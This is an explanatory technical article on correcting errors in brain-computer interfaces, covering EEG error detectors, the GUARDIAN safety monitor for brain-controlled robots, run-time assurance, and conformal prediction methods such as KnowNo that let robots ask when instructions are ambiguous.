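If a detector is equally accurate on right and wrong actions, the error rate after correction equals the detector's own, however good the original interface was. The live detector in the racing game misses far more errors than the best offline detector would, but its break-even point is lower because it raises fewer false alarms. It is therefore better for a fairly reliable interface, while the offline detector would be better for one that errs 30% of the time.

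As an interface improves, its checker has to improve too. Rearranging the condition gives f < tp/(1 − p), so the false-alarm rate can be no higher than roughly the original error rate. If an interface is wrong 1% of the time and its checker catches 75% of errors, the checker's false-alarm rate must be below 0.76%. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 400 right actions in a row without a false alarm. Raising the checker's threshold lowers the false-alarm rate, but it also reduces the share of errors the checker catches.

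The system could also check its reversals. A person who sees it reverse a right action should also produce an error response, which could restore the action. Suppose that the second check has the same error rates as the first and errs independently. For the interface with 10% errors, the first check makes 1,200 reversals, 450 of them wrong. The second check would restore about 338 of the 450 but spoil about 38 of the 750 right reversals, which lowers the final error rate from 7% to 4%. For the interface with 1% errors, the final rate would be 1.5%, still worse than with no checker. The second check does well because errors are much more common among reversals than among the original commands. But it is doubtful that the two checks would err independently, because someone who isn't looking at the screen will miss both errors, and whatever disturbed the first recording may also disturb the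 second.

### When some errors are worse than others

The break-even formula counts every error equally. Let c_e be the cost of leaving a wrong action in place and c_s the cost of spoiling a right one. Correction saves ptc_e on average and costs (1 − p)fc_s, so it is worthwhile when

p > fc_s / (tc_e + fc_s)

Suppose a wrong command could drive a wheelchair off a kerb, so that letting it through is ten times as bad as reversing a correct command. With t = 75% and f = 5%, automatic correction is then worthwhile if more than about 0.7% of commands are wrong. For a call to a carer, cancelling a real call may be ten times as bad as letting an unwanted one through. Automatic cancellation is then worthwhile only if more than 40% of calls are unwanted.

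In typing, when the checker deletes a wrong letter, the user still has to select the right one but doesn't have to select backspace first, so the checker saves one selection. When it deletes a right letter, the user has to select it again, which adds one selection. The gain and the loss are equal, so the break-even point remains 6.25%, provided the user would have corrected every wrong letter. The checker helps more if some wrong letters would otherwise have remained in the text.

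These formulas are averages over many actions, but the checker judges one action at a time. If it produces a calibrated probability that the latest action was wrong, it should undo the action when that probability is above c_s/(c_s + c_e). This is the threshold for acting from the email example, with the undo as the action. The system can also be more cautious about undoing a command decoded with high confidence than one the first decoder nearly rejected.

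*Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) applies a similar idea to a perception system that can add EEG to its other data. Adding EEG can improve predictions on average but still make many individual predictions worse. The researchers therefore define the *system gain* for each case as the prediction loss without EEG minus the loss with it, so a positive gain means EEG helped. The system can't know the gain in advance, so it has to predict when EEG is likely to help.

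The paper also measures whether an improvement depends on brain activity from the right moment, by comparing matched EEG with randomly paired recordings. Automatic undo needs a similar test, because a checker with access to the game could learn to catch errors without using brain activity. In a racing game, for example, it could learn that a lane change towards an obstacle is probably unwanted. If a checker corrected errors just as well with brain recordings from other lane changes, its success would come from something other than the person's response.

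### The deadline for an undo

The brain's error response comes after the action, so the system has to record enough brain activity to detect the error, run the classifier, and complete the reversal while the action can still be undone. In the racing game, the player had about three to four seconds to react to obstacles. The classifier used the first second after a lane change, which left two to three seconds for the computation and the return to the original lane. The game also blocked further lane changes for three seconds after each one.

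Offline results can make a detector look faster than it is. Weger and colleagues' offline analysis used half-second windows and plotted each result at the middle of its window. A result plotted 300 milliseconds after a lane change therefore includes brain activity up to 550 milliseconds after it, so a live system could not have produced that result before 550 milliseconds.

A deadline reduces the benefit of correction even if the detector is perfect. Suppose that only a share r of reversals finish in time, and that late ones have no effect. The remaining error is then

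p(1 − rt) + (1 − p)rf

If half of the reversals come too late, the interface's error rate falls from 10% to only 8.5%, instead of 7%. The break-even point stays the same, because late reversals of correct actions also have no effect. But a late reversal can also cause harm. For example, a car could crash if it swerves back just as it draws level with an obstacle in its original lane.

Many actions leave much less time to correct an error than the game does. A prosthetic foot is off the ground for only about half a second at a brisk walk, so a checker that needs a full second of brain activity can't prevent a stumble. A message such as the one from Portland may reach its recipient at once, and deleting it doesn't help once the recipient has read it. A robot arm can return to its starting position but can't undo breaking a glass. In these cases, the system has to catch the error before the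 consequence, for example by gating or briefly delaying the action.

Holding back each message for two seconds would make an otherwise irreversible action reversible. The screen would show the message about to be sent, and an error response during those two seconds would cancel it. If 1% of 10,000 messages were wrong, a checker that catches 75% of errors would stop 75 wrong messages and add 20,000 seconds of waiting, or about four and a half minutes for each wrong message stopped. That delay seems reasonable for messages that could cause serious embarrassment, but the checker would also cancel 495 correct messages, which the person would have to send again.

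An interface can also gain time by looking for signs of an error before it is complete. Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, use motor cortex activity that precedes an error to dampen errors in a person's cursor control. A cursor that slows down when an error seems likely can still reach its target, so a false alarm causes a short delay instead of cancelling a whole command.

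### "That's not what I meant"

In the cases so far, the machine misreads a person's command. *Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* (Uko, October 2026) describes a system meant for AI that acts more independently. The system detects a person's unspoken response of "that's not what I meant" from brainwaves, so that the AI can recognize a misunderstanding. The underlying study, *Neural Value Alignment*, by Xin Xu and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST and Microsoft Research Asia, appeared online in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics* in August.

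The researchers recorded EEG while people watched an AI perform tasks, and looked for two responses. A *reward prediction error* occurs when the AI pursues the wrong goal. A *state prediction error* occurs when the AI has the right goal but pursues it in a way the person didn't expect. If a thirsty person wants a robot to bring a bottle of water, a robot that tidies the bottle away causes a reward prediction error, while one that brings a cup instead causes a state prediction error. The two errors produced different patterns of brain activity, and a third appeared when both occurred together. A deep-learning model could infer from the EEG how the person was interpreting the AI's behaviour.

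Distinguishing between the two errors lets the AI do more than undo an action. After a state prediction error, it keeps its goal and changes its method, and after a reward prediction error, it searches for the goal again. In simulations, an AI that used both signals adapted faster when a person's goal suddenly changed than an AI that used only one signal or relied on the person's behaviour alone. It also adapted faster than existing methods when some of the brain feedback was missing.

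KAIST announced that the technology lets AI revise its actions in real time, but reported the improvement only for simulations. It did not say how many people took part or how accurately the model recognized either response. Without those accuracy figures, nobody can calculate whether the corrections would outnumber the new errors. The simulations also don't show whether people's responses would stay the same over hours of work with an AI that kept adjusting to them.

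Confusing the two signals could also cause new errors. Suppose that 90 of an AI's 100 mistakes concern the method and 10 the goal, and that the decoder labels each kind correctly 80% of the time. It would label 26 mistakes as wrong goals, but 18 of those would actually concern the method. The AI would then abandon a correct goal more than twice as often as it corrected a wrong one.

Conversation is even harder, because a lane change happens at a known moment, while a person may gradually come to disagree with a spoken answer. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) identifies two obstacles to decoding agreement from speech: the response has no clear starting point, and researchers have no reliable record of when the person agreed. The study used two kinds of conversation to produce mental workload and agreement, and matched the output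 of a continuous EEG classifier to individual words.

A continuous classifier also has many more chances to raise a false alarm. If it made a separate decision every second and wrongly flagged 5% of them, it would interrupt an hour of agreeable conversation 180 times. The racing-game checker avoids this because it classifies only the second after each lane change. A conversational system could check for a response only at certain points, such as when the AI names the action it is about to take.

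### Asking instead of undoing

*When Noticing Is Not a Command* (Nguyen and Mayer, 2026) discusses household cleaning robots that use EEG. A person may notice a crumb on the floor without wanting the robot to do anything about it. If the interface treats every reaction as a command, it has what designers call the "Midas touch" problem. An error response can mislead the robot in the same way if a person is surprised by an action but would rather let it continue. Nguyen and Mayer propose that the robot treat a brain signal as a suggestion with some probability of being right, and let the person confirm or veto it.

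Asking before undoing could make a checker useful even when most of its flags are false. For the interface with 1% errors, the checker raised 570 flags in 10,000 actions, and only 75 were right. If the system asked "Undo?" after each flag and the person always answered correctly, 25 errors would remain, compared with 100 without a checker and 520 with automatic undo. The person would have to answer 570 questions, 495 of them unnecessary, each before the deadline for the undo. A person who can answer only through the brain interface also has to rely on the decoder that made the original mistake.

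## Halting a robot when the brain signal is unreliable

A robot arm can't undo dropping a cup, so a brain-controlled robot also needs a safeguard that works before the robot moves. *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (Kim and Parker Jones, 2025) describes GUARDIAN, a monitor between an EEG decoder and a robot. It halts the robot if the brain signal looks unreliable or the planned action looks impossible or unsafe.

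### Checks on the signal and the plan

The decoder assigns a probability to each of four commands, which the user gives by imagining moving a body part: the left hand for "grasp", the right hand for "release", the feet for "move to" and the tongue for "rotate". Decoders are often overconfident, so GUARDIAN mixes these probabilities with an even 25% for each command before checking them.

The first check measures how undecided the decoder is, using *entropy*. For probabilities p₁ to p₄, the normalized entropy is

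H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄) / ln 4

H is 0 when one command has all the probability and 1 when all four are equally likely. GUARDIAN halts the robot if H is 0.75 or more.

The top guess can be unreliable even when entropy is low. When the decoder is EEGNet, one of those tested, its output makes up 80% of the mixture. If EEGNet gives "grasp" 70% and each other command 10%, H is 0.79 and the robot halts. If it gives "grasp" and "release" 50% each, H is 0.73, so this check lets the robot act even though the two commands are tied.

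The second check looks for muscle activity, because a clenched jaw or tense neck produces electrical signals that can swamp those from the brain. GUARDIAN measures signal strength between 20 and 45 hertz at each electrode and compares it with the person's normal level. It halts the robot if the average across electrodes is at least 2.5 standard deviations above normal. Averaging can hide a disturbance at a few electrodes. If 5 of 22 electrodes are 10 standard deviations above normal and the rest are normal, the average is only 2.3.

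The third check compares the decoder's last ten top guesses, made a hundredth of a second apart, and halts the robot if the guess has changed three or more times.

If the signal passes, a planner turns the command into a sequence of steps. GUARDIAN then checks that the objects are within reach, that the robot's configurations are safe, and that each transition is valid. For example, the robot can grasp an item only if it is at the item's location with an empty hand. These checks can rule out impossible commands, but if the robot could either move or rotate, they don't show which one the person wanted. If any check on the signal or the plan fails, the robot halts and stays idle.

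### The test on recorded signals

Kim and Parker Jones tested GUARDIAN on a public set of EEG recordings from nine healthy people, so nobody was controlling a robot live. The recordings cover 5,184 trials, and in each one an arrow showed the person which of the four movements to imagine.

The four decoders were right on only 27% to 46% of test trials, and random guessing would get 25%. The most overconfident one had an average confidence of 73% but was right only 30% of the time. *Brain-Language-Action (BLA) Models* (Plashchinsky, 2026) reports a higher average accuracy on the same recordings, 63% for the best of nine designs. However, that test held out a tenth of each person's data, which is probably easier than predicting a later session.

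With GUARDIAN, the "safety rate" was 94–97%, and the monitor halted on 52–71% of trials. When the researchers removed components one at a time, the safety rate fell to 85–87% without the entropy check and to 82–89% without the mixing step. It fell less, to 91–95%, without the muscle, flip or plan check. A monitor that used only the decoder's confidence had a safety rate of 71–78%.

### How many wrong commands get through

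The safety rate is the share of trials in which the monitor made the right decision, halting on a wrong guess or allowing a right one. A monitor can therefore score well with a poor decoder by always halting. With the weakest decoder, which is wrong 73% of the time, such a monitor would score 73%, although the robot would never do anything. For the three weaker decoders, a monitor using confidence alone scored less than two percentage points higher than one that always halted would.

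A person using the robot needs to know how often it carries out the wrong command. The paper doesn't state this, but the published rates imply it. Let a be the share of trials the decoder gets right, h the share halted and s the safety rate. Let w be the share of all trials in which a wrong command gets through, and r the share in which the monitor halts a right one. The monitor's mistakes are w + r = 1 − s. The halts consist of the wrong guesses it caught and the right ones it stopped, so h = (1 − a − w) + r. Solving for w gives

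w = (2 − a − h − s) / 2

With RealIntent, the weakest decoder, GUARDIAN allows 28.8 commands per 100 trials. The fraction of trials in which it allows a wrong command is w = (2 − 0.27 − 0.712 − 0.97)/2 = 0.024, so about 8% of the allowed commands are wrong.

| Decoder | Right guesses | Trials halted | Safety rate | Score for always halting | Wrong share of allowed commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
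| EEGNet | 46% | 52.3% | 94.2% | 54% | 7.9% |
| Riemannian | 30% | 68.1% | 95.8% | 70% | 9.6% |
| Lightweight CNN | 28% | 70.4% | 96.3% | 72% | 9.0% |
| RealIntent | 27% | 71.2% | 97.0% | 73% | 8.3% |

This calculation assumes that all three published rates describe the same trials and that the researchers computed the safety rate as they defined it. The true share of allowed commands that were wrong could be higher, because the paper's breakdown of the 5.8% of cases in which monitoring failed lists only ways for a wrong command to get through, not needless halts. If all 5.8% were wrong commands that got through, about 12% of EEGNet's allowed commands would be wrong.

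Even an 8% error rate adds up over a task. If errors are independent, a ten-command task has only a 42% chance of containing no wrong action. The person would also need about 35 attempts to get ten commands past the monitor. Still, a robot that acted on every guess from the weakest decoder would be wrong 73% of the time, so GUARDIAN would be a large improvement if its published rates are right.

The safety rate can also rise while the system becomes less useful. Over a 50-minute session, the decoder's accuracy fell from 48% to 43%, but the safety rate rose from 93.8% to 95.2% because the monitor halted more often. By the same calculation, the number of right actions per 100 attempts fell from 46 to 40. It would be more informative to report separately the share of executed commands that were wrong and the share of intended commands that the robot carried out.

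### Figures that do not fit together

The published rates imply that GUARDIAN stopped 97% of the weakest decoder's wrong commands and allowed 98% of its right ones. But the decoder's confidence is a poor guide to which commands are wrong. When RealIntent was about 94% confident, it was right only 41% of the time, and it was no more accurate at 85% confidence than at 25%. The entropy check uses the same probabilities, and Kim and Parker Jones report that it caused more halts than any other check. It is hard to see how 92% of the commands that passed could have been right.

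Several other figures conflict:

- For the Riemannian decoder, the mixture contains 50% of the even split. Its entropy therefore can't fall below 0.77, even if the decoder is certain, and the check as defined should halt every trial. The reported figure is 68%.
- One table includes a threshold at which the monitor halts every trial. The safety rate should then equal the decoder's error rate, but for the Riemannian decoder it is 62% instead of 70%.
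- The same table gives a best score of 57% to 70% for confidence alone, compared with 71% to 78% in the ablations.
- In a separate test with added noise, the safety rate on clean recordings was 36.5%, far below the 94% to 97% in the main test.
- The stated causes account for less than three-quarters of the halts.
- The statistical test of the noise result gives t = 9.9 from the numbers shown, not the reported 3.28. This slip understates the effect.

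Some of these may be errors in the write-up rather than the experiment. The researchers published their code, so others can rerun the test and count the wrong commands directly. Until then, the safety rate is weak evidence that GUARDIAN would protect people.

### False starts at rest

Every trial in the GUARDIAN test contained an imagined movement, so every wrong guess mistook one movement for another. The test did not measure how often the robot would move when the person wanted nothing from it, which is the case for most of the day.

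Sultan, Sangani and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCommitSSM*, recorded EEG, muscle activity and eye movements from 32 adults doing five everyday tasks, such as picking up a dropped bottle or switching on a fan. Their model scores how ready the person is to act. The system passes on a command only if this score stays above a threshold for several readings in a row, and it resets only when the score falls below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the thresholds prevents the robot from repeatedly stopping and starting when the score hovers around one value.

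In tests on people outside its training data, the cautious system made about 11 false starts per hour of rest (0.75 per 1,000 readings, at four readings a second). A standard model with the same start rule made about 93 per hour. But the cautious system started in only 30% of the trials in which the person acted, compared with 85% for the standard model.

The researchers then replayed recordings from 42 trials through a real robot arm. When readiness alone triggered movement, the arm made a false start in 11.9% of runs. When a feasible target on camera was enough to trigger movement, it made a false start in every run, since a bottle can be within reach without anyone wanting it. Requiring both conditions reduced false starts to 7.1% of runs. The full system, which also waited for the target to remain feasible and had an intermediate "assist" state, reduced them to 2.4%.

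That last figure is one run out of 42, so the true rate could be as high as 12%. The full system also completed 97.6% of tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier test, where most trials produced no movement. Sultan and colleagues counted each failed run as zero seconds, so their times of 46 seconds for the full system and 17 for the readiness-only version exaggerate how much slower the full system is. Dividing by the success rates gives about 47 and 41 seconds per completed task.

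### A simple monitor around a complex controller

GUARDIAN applies a much older engineering idea, *run-time assurance*. Engineers often can't prove that a complex controller, such as a neural network, will always behave safely, but they can surround it with a monitor and a backup controller that are simple enough to verify. The monitor lets the main controller's commands through until the next one would endanger the system, then hands control to the backup. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain that this keeps the system safe whatever the main controller does, provided the model of the physical system is accurate enough. Engineers can then replace the main controller without repeating the safety proof.

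The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its ground-collision system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The monitor has to intervene while the backup can still work. For a car driving towards a wall at speed v, with maximum braking a and distance d, the condition is

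v² ≤ 2ad

A safety monitor must trigger while there is still time to stop. A car travelling at 100 miles per hour needs about 125 metres to stop when braking at 8 metres per second squared, so a monitor that triggers two feet from a wall is too late to prevent a crash. GUARDIAN's checks take less than a millisecond, but the decoder reads at least a second of EEG at a time. A robot hand moving at half a metre per second travels half a metre in one second, so it could move a long way before a change in the signal affected the result.

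ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) sets out this design for aircraft, mainly drones. It specifies a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function around a component that conventional methods can't certify. Under the standard, designers must make the protective parts as reliable as a safety assessment requires.

Run-time assurance works best when sensors can measure the danger directly, as with altitude or distance. Even then, it protects only what its rules cover. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most run-time assurance filters for vehicles check for collisions and similar local hazards, but not whether a command leaves the vehicle able to complete its mission. GUARDIAN's plan checks suit this approach because a robot can measure whether an object is within reach. But no sensor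 measures what the person wants, so GUARDIAN's signal checks have to rely mostly on the decoder's own output to assess the decoder.

### When standing still is not safe

GUARDIAN's backup is to halt, on the assumption that halting is safe. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a car or a helicopter-like drone can often come to rest somewhere safe, but a fixed-wing aeroplane has to keep flying, for example in a circle, and a spacecraft needs a safe orbit. Halting a prosthetic leg can also be unsafe, because its wearer may be standing on it.

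Whether a robot arm can safely stop depends on what it is doing. An arm that halts above an empty table is harmless. One that halts while tipping hot tea towards someone's mouth may keep pouring, and one that halts while gripping a wrist keeps gripping. The person being gripped may tense up in pain, which could trigger the muscle check and block the command to let go. The safe fallback is to loosen the grip on a person, but to keep hold of a hot cup until the arm can set it down. Designers therefore need a verified fallback for each kind of action, and a way to make the robot stop or let go without using the EEG decoder.

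Unnecessary halts can also make people abandon the safeguard. Engineers ranked the requirements for the F-16 system in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, so the designers made it wait until after an alert pilot would have acted. A lift's door sensor, by contrast, can raise many false alarms because reopening the doors unnecessarily does little harm. GUARDIAN halts on more than half of all attempts. Its users might accept this for a robot that handles knives, but probably not for one that changes television channels.

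### From commands to suggestions

Companies now hope to connect brain signals to much more capable AI. OpenAI said in *Investing in Merge Labs* (January 2026) that brain interfaces would benefit from AI that can interpret intent and work reliably with "limited and noisy signals". A language model can supply context that the signal lacks, but it can also turn a small decoding error into a larger action.

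Plashchinsky connected an EEG decoder to a small language model to control a drone, though no drone flew under live brain control. The model receives a written instruction defining what each of four imagined movements currently means, so the same four signals can select from seven actions. It got 90% of output tokens right for the four people whose signals were easiest to decode. Each action consists of three tokens, one each for forward or backward movement, turning and height. Most of these tokens are "neutral", so a model that always output the hover command would get 71% of them right if the seven actions were equally common. At 90% per token, anywhere from 70% to 90% of whole commands could be right. Changing what a signal means also creates a new source of substitution errors, since the person may remember the wrong instruction.

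It is safer to use the signal where a wrong reading would do little harm. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a system that checks for signs of dissatisfaction while a person views a language model's answer, and has the model refine the answer if it finds them. A false alarm wastes some time and may discard a good first draft, but it doesn't cause any physical movement.

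Nguyen and Mayer propose two brain readings for their cleaning robot. The first estimates whether the person has noticed something relevant, such as a spill. The robot then gives a quiet cue, such as a chime or a light, and the second reading classifies the person's response as confirmation, veto or uncertainty. The robot acts only on a confirmation. Suppose someone notices 50 bits of dirt in a day and wants the robot to clean up 5. If the second reading confirms 80% of the wanted jobs and 10% of the unwanted ones, the robot does 4 wanted jobs and 4.5 unwanted ones. If it acted on everything the person noticed, it would do 5 wanted jobs and 45 unwanted ones. The remaining errors might be tolerable when the robot is cleaning up crumbs, but not when it is throwing things away. Nguyen and Mayer have proposed a study in which a hidden operator controls the robot, to learn how people respond to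 such cues when alone, busy or with guests.

As with the Portland message, the confirmation has to be independent of the first reading. *Brain-Prompt Injection* (Tai, 2026) found that agreement between two decoders of the same brain signal does not prove that the person intended the command.

*Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues for giving language-model agents a larger role. In its example, a person with severe motor impairments forms a general goal, and the agent asks clarifying questions that the person answers with a neural "yes" or "no". This needs fewer distinct signals than spelling out a command. If the agent's guess is 60% likely to be right and the decoder reads either answer correctly 80% of the time, a decoded "yes" raises that likelihood to about 86%. If the agent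 asks three times and the decoding errors are independent, a majority of "yes" readings raises it to 93%.

Repeated questions slow a robot down when each answer takes a long time to decode. Kim's *Safe & Intelligent Brain-Robot Interfaces* reports on NOIR, a separate project in which people used EEG to direct a robot through household tasks. A task took 20 minutes on average, and human decisions and decoding accounted for about 80% of that time. A later version chose the right object 88% of the time, up from 81%, and the right skill 61% of the time, up from 42%.

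Chen and colleagues also discuss the objection that an agent could burden a user who can communicate only slowly, because the user would have to watch for plausible mistakes and correct them through the same slow channel. They reply that better models will make fewer mistakes, and that agents can report their confidence and ask when a signal is ambiguous. Those reports and questions help only if the agent's confidence is reliable, which it was not for the decoders in the GUARDIAN test. They also propose measuring how often users override the agent, and treat a high rate as a sign of active supervision. But a high rate could equally mean that the agent keeps misunderstanding, and a low rate that the user is too tired to object.

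## Robots that ask when an instruction is ambiguous

A spoken instruction is much easier to decode than an EEG signal, but it can leave out something the robot needs to know. If someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, the robot can't tell which one they mean, even if it recognizes every word. If one of the bowls is metal, a wrong guess could start a fire. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when such a robot should ask. Later researchers have extended and tested the method's statistical guarantee.

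### From scores to a question

KnowNo gives a language model the instruction and a description of the scene. The model writes four different options for the next action, labelled A to D, and KnowNo adds E, "an option not listed here". KnowNo then has the model pick one and records the probability it gives to each letter. It compares letters instead of whole sentences because language models tend to give longer sentences lower probabilities, whatever they mean.

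These probabilities are only scores, since the model may be badly overconfident. *Conformal prediction* uses them to build a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability, 1 − ε. It needs N calibration cases in which someone has labelled the right option, and works as follows:

1. For each calibration case, compute κ = 1 − (the score of the right option). A high κ means the model thought the right option unlikely.
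2. Sort the N values from lowest to highest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q̂.
3. In a new case, keep every option with a score of at least 1 − q̂.
4. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask the person, who picks the right option or stops the robot if it isn't there.

Suppose there are nine calibration cases and the target is 80%. The right options scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10, so the values of κ (one minus the score) run from 0.05 to 0.90. The cutoff is the value of κ at position 10 × 0.8 = 8 in ascending order, which is 0.70, so the robot keeps options that score at least 0.30. For "place the bowl in the microwave", the model gives the plastic bowl 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.37, so the robot keeps both and asks. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and the model had given it 0.91, the robot would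 have kept only that option and acted.

The guarantee follows from counting ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the nine calibration cases, its κ is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks in the combined list. The set includes the right option when κ is no higher than the eighth-lowest calibration value, which is true for eight of the ten ranks.

This argument holds even if the scores are poor. A poor model or a stricter target leads to a lower threshold, larger sets and more questions. In the example, a 90% target lowers the threshold to 0.10. At 95%, the rule requires a tenth value when there are only nine, so the robot would have to keep every option. A 95% target needs at least 19 calibration cases, and a 99% target at least 99.

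The 80% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. With only nine calibration cases, there is a 7% chance that the robot's true rate will be below 60%. Ren and colleagues use 400 cases and calibrate for a higher rate than they want, so that they can be 99% sure of reaching the one they want. For a rate of 85%, they have to calibrate for about 89%.

### The experiments of 2023

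Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on a simulated robot arm that moved blocks and bowls. The instructions were vague about which objects to move, how many, or where to put them. KnowNo came closer overall to an 85% target than any of five alternatives. The most similar alternative, Simple Set, adds options in order of score until the scores total 1 − ε, without calibration.

They then tried real robots, with Google's PaLM 2 as the language model. One arm sorted toy food according to the preferences of a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked sweets. A mobile robot in an office kitchen put things away, threw them out or put them in a microwave. To compare how often each method asked for help, the researchers adjusted Simple Set to produce as many correct plans as KnowNo.

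| Task and target | Method | Right plans | Tasks completed | Decisions on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| | Never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met both targets, but the food-sorting robot needed help at some point in 92% of trials. In the kitchen, the robot completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan, which the guarantee doesn't cover. When the researchers replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E over A and B, KnowNo still met its target but had to ask for help in 86% of cases.

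Pathak and Krishna found a similar weakness in newer models that diagnosed a robot's failures. When the researchers moved "cannot be determined" from last to first in the list of answers, one model went from choosing it every time to almost never choosing it. If a model is sensitive to order in this way, the conformal guarantee holds only if the options come in the same order during calibration and use.

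### What an 85% guarantee allows

The guarantee covers the average over all instructions, not the cases in which the robot acts without asking. In the kitchen, the robot acted without asking in 33% of cases, and 13% of all plans were wrong. Under the guarantee, the error rate when it acted without asking could have been anywhere from 0% to 39%. It would be 39% if the robot carried out every wrong plan without asking, and 0% if the person stopped every wrong plan because the right option was missing.

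The guarantee also gives the wrong drink and a kitchen fire equal weight. If 100 of 1,000 instructions involve a hazard, a robot could get all 100 wrong and still meet an 85% target. In the example above, a robot that scores the plastic bowl 0.91 and the metal one 0.06 would act without asking, because only the plastic bowl scores at least 0.30. If those scores are accurate and a fire is 100 times as bad as a question, acting has at least six times the expected harm of asking.

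One remedy is to calibrate hazardous instructions separately, with a stricter target. A 99% target would require at least 99 labelled cases that involve hazards, which may be hard to collect. *Introspective Planning* (2024) measures how often the set includes unsafe options, and reports that its method of reasoning about ambiguity included them less often than KnowNo did. A 2024 method by Lidard and colleagues adds the risk of each uncertain choice to KnowNo's calculation.

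Researchers can also apply the guarantee to different events. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), people watched recordings of a robot and flagged unsafe behaviour. Conformal prediction then marked out a region of similar situations that contains a chosen share of future errors, so a warning system based on that region has a guaranteed miss rate. The researchers used this system to detect when a small drone would fail to fly through a gate. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, which need a separate test.

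### When the kitchen changes

The counting argument fails if new cases differ from the calibration cases. A robot calibrated in an office kitchen may meet different objects and habits of speech in someone's home. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its calibration cases in the home where it will work, with the resident stating what they meant. Labelling 400 one-step cases took the researchers about an hour and a half.

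The guarantee may hold in practice when test conditions differ only mildly from calibration conditions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, calibrated a planner on a simulated grid containing keys, balls, boxes and doors, then tested it on 80 missions in a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. The planner reached a correct plan, with help, in 98% of missions, above the 95% target. However, the kinds of mission were the same in both grids.

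Training changes the movements a robot proposes, so they no longer match those in the calibration data. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) therefore recalibrate their system after each round of training.

### Plans of several steps

A separate 95% guarantee at each step isn't enough for a ten-step plan. If errors are independent, all ten prediction sets contain the right action only about 60% of the time. The steps also can't serve as separate calibration cases, because what the robot does at one step affects what it sees at the next.

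Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole plans. A plan's score is the lowest score the model gives to the right action at any step. If the right actions score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the plan scores 0.4. They calculate a threshold from these plan scores and apply it at every step. A plan's lowest score clears the threshold exactly when all its scores do, so the robot can check each step without knowing the later ones. With the chosen probability, the sets at all steps contain the right action. This does not assume that errors are independent.

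The calibration plans show only what happens after correct actions, so they don't measure how well the robot recovers from a mistake. The guarantee still holds, because a plan with a mistake already counts as a failure. However, the hardest step of each calibration plan sets its score, which lowers the threshold and can make the robot ask needless questions at easy steps. Labelling 400 plans also took about four hours.

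### When the robot can't do what the person wants

Yuan and colleagues drop KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out whatever it decides on. Their robot arm generates ten possible movements, and a learned model predicts the result of each. A vision-language model then describes the results in words and compares them with the instruction to produce a set of plausible options, which can include "none of the above". If the set contains one movement, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks what the person meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to guide the arm by remote control and learns from the correction.

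This separates two problems that need different kinds of help. In a task with a cup and two bins, people had to control the robot arm about 6% of the time, compared with 10% when they watched and intervened as they saw fit.

The vision-language model was too confident at first. Told to put a block in the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand, it chose the right-hand hole when every proposed movement led there, without accounting for the possibility that the user was left-handed. Yuan and colleagues had it first list what the user might mean and how likely each meaning was, then score the options under each meaning. With these scores, the system reached its 85% target and asked less often than with the other scores they tried. The test had only 40 cases, and 34 successes out of 40 would be consistent with a true rate between about 71% and 93%.

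### Asking at the right time

A robot can meet any target by asking every time, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that it asks only when the instruction is ambiguous. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions. In one pair, the kitchen has several mugs, and the robot is told to pour coffee into either "a ceramic mug" or, in the ambiguous version, just "a mug". The robot should ask about preferences, such as which mug to use, but usually not about common sense, such as whether to wash the vegetables for a salad.

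KnowNo and two other conformal methods did badly, typically asking either nearly always or never, whether or not the instruction was ambiguous. On questions of preference, the overlap between their prediction sets and the objects the person might have meant was below 20%. Prompting the model to label its best guess "certain" or "uncertain" gave more accurate predictions in most cases. Ivanova and colleagues also repeated the test on KnowNo's original kitchen instructions and got a result similar to the published one, with 79% success and questions in 80% of cases. Those instructions involve a single step and only three or four objects. The language models in both tests are now old.

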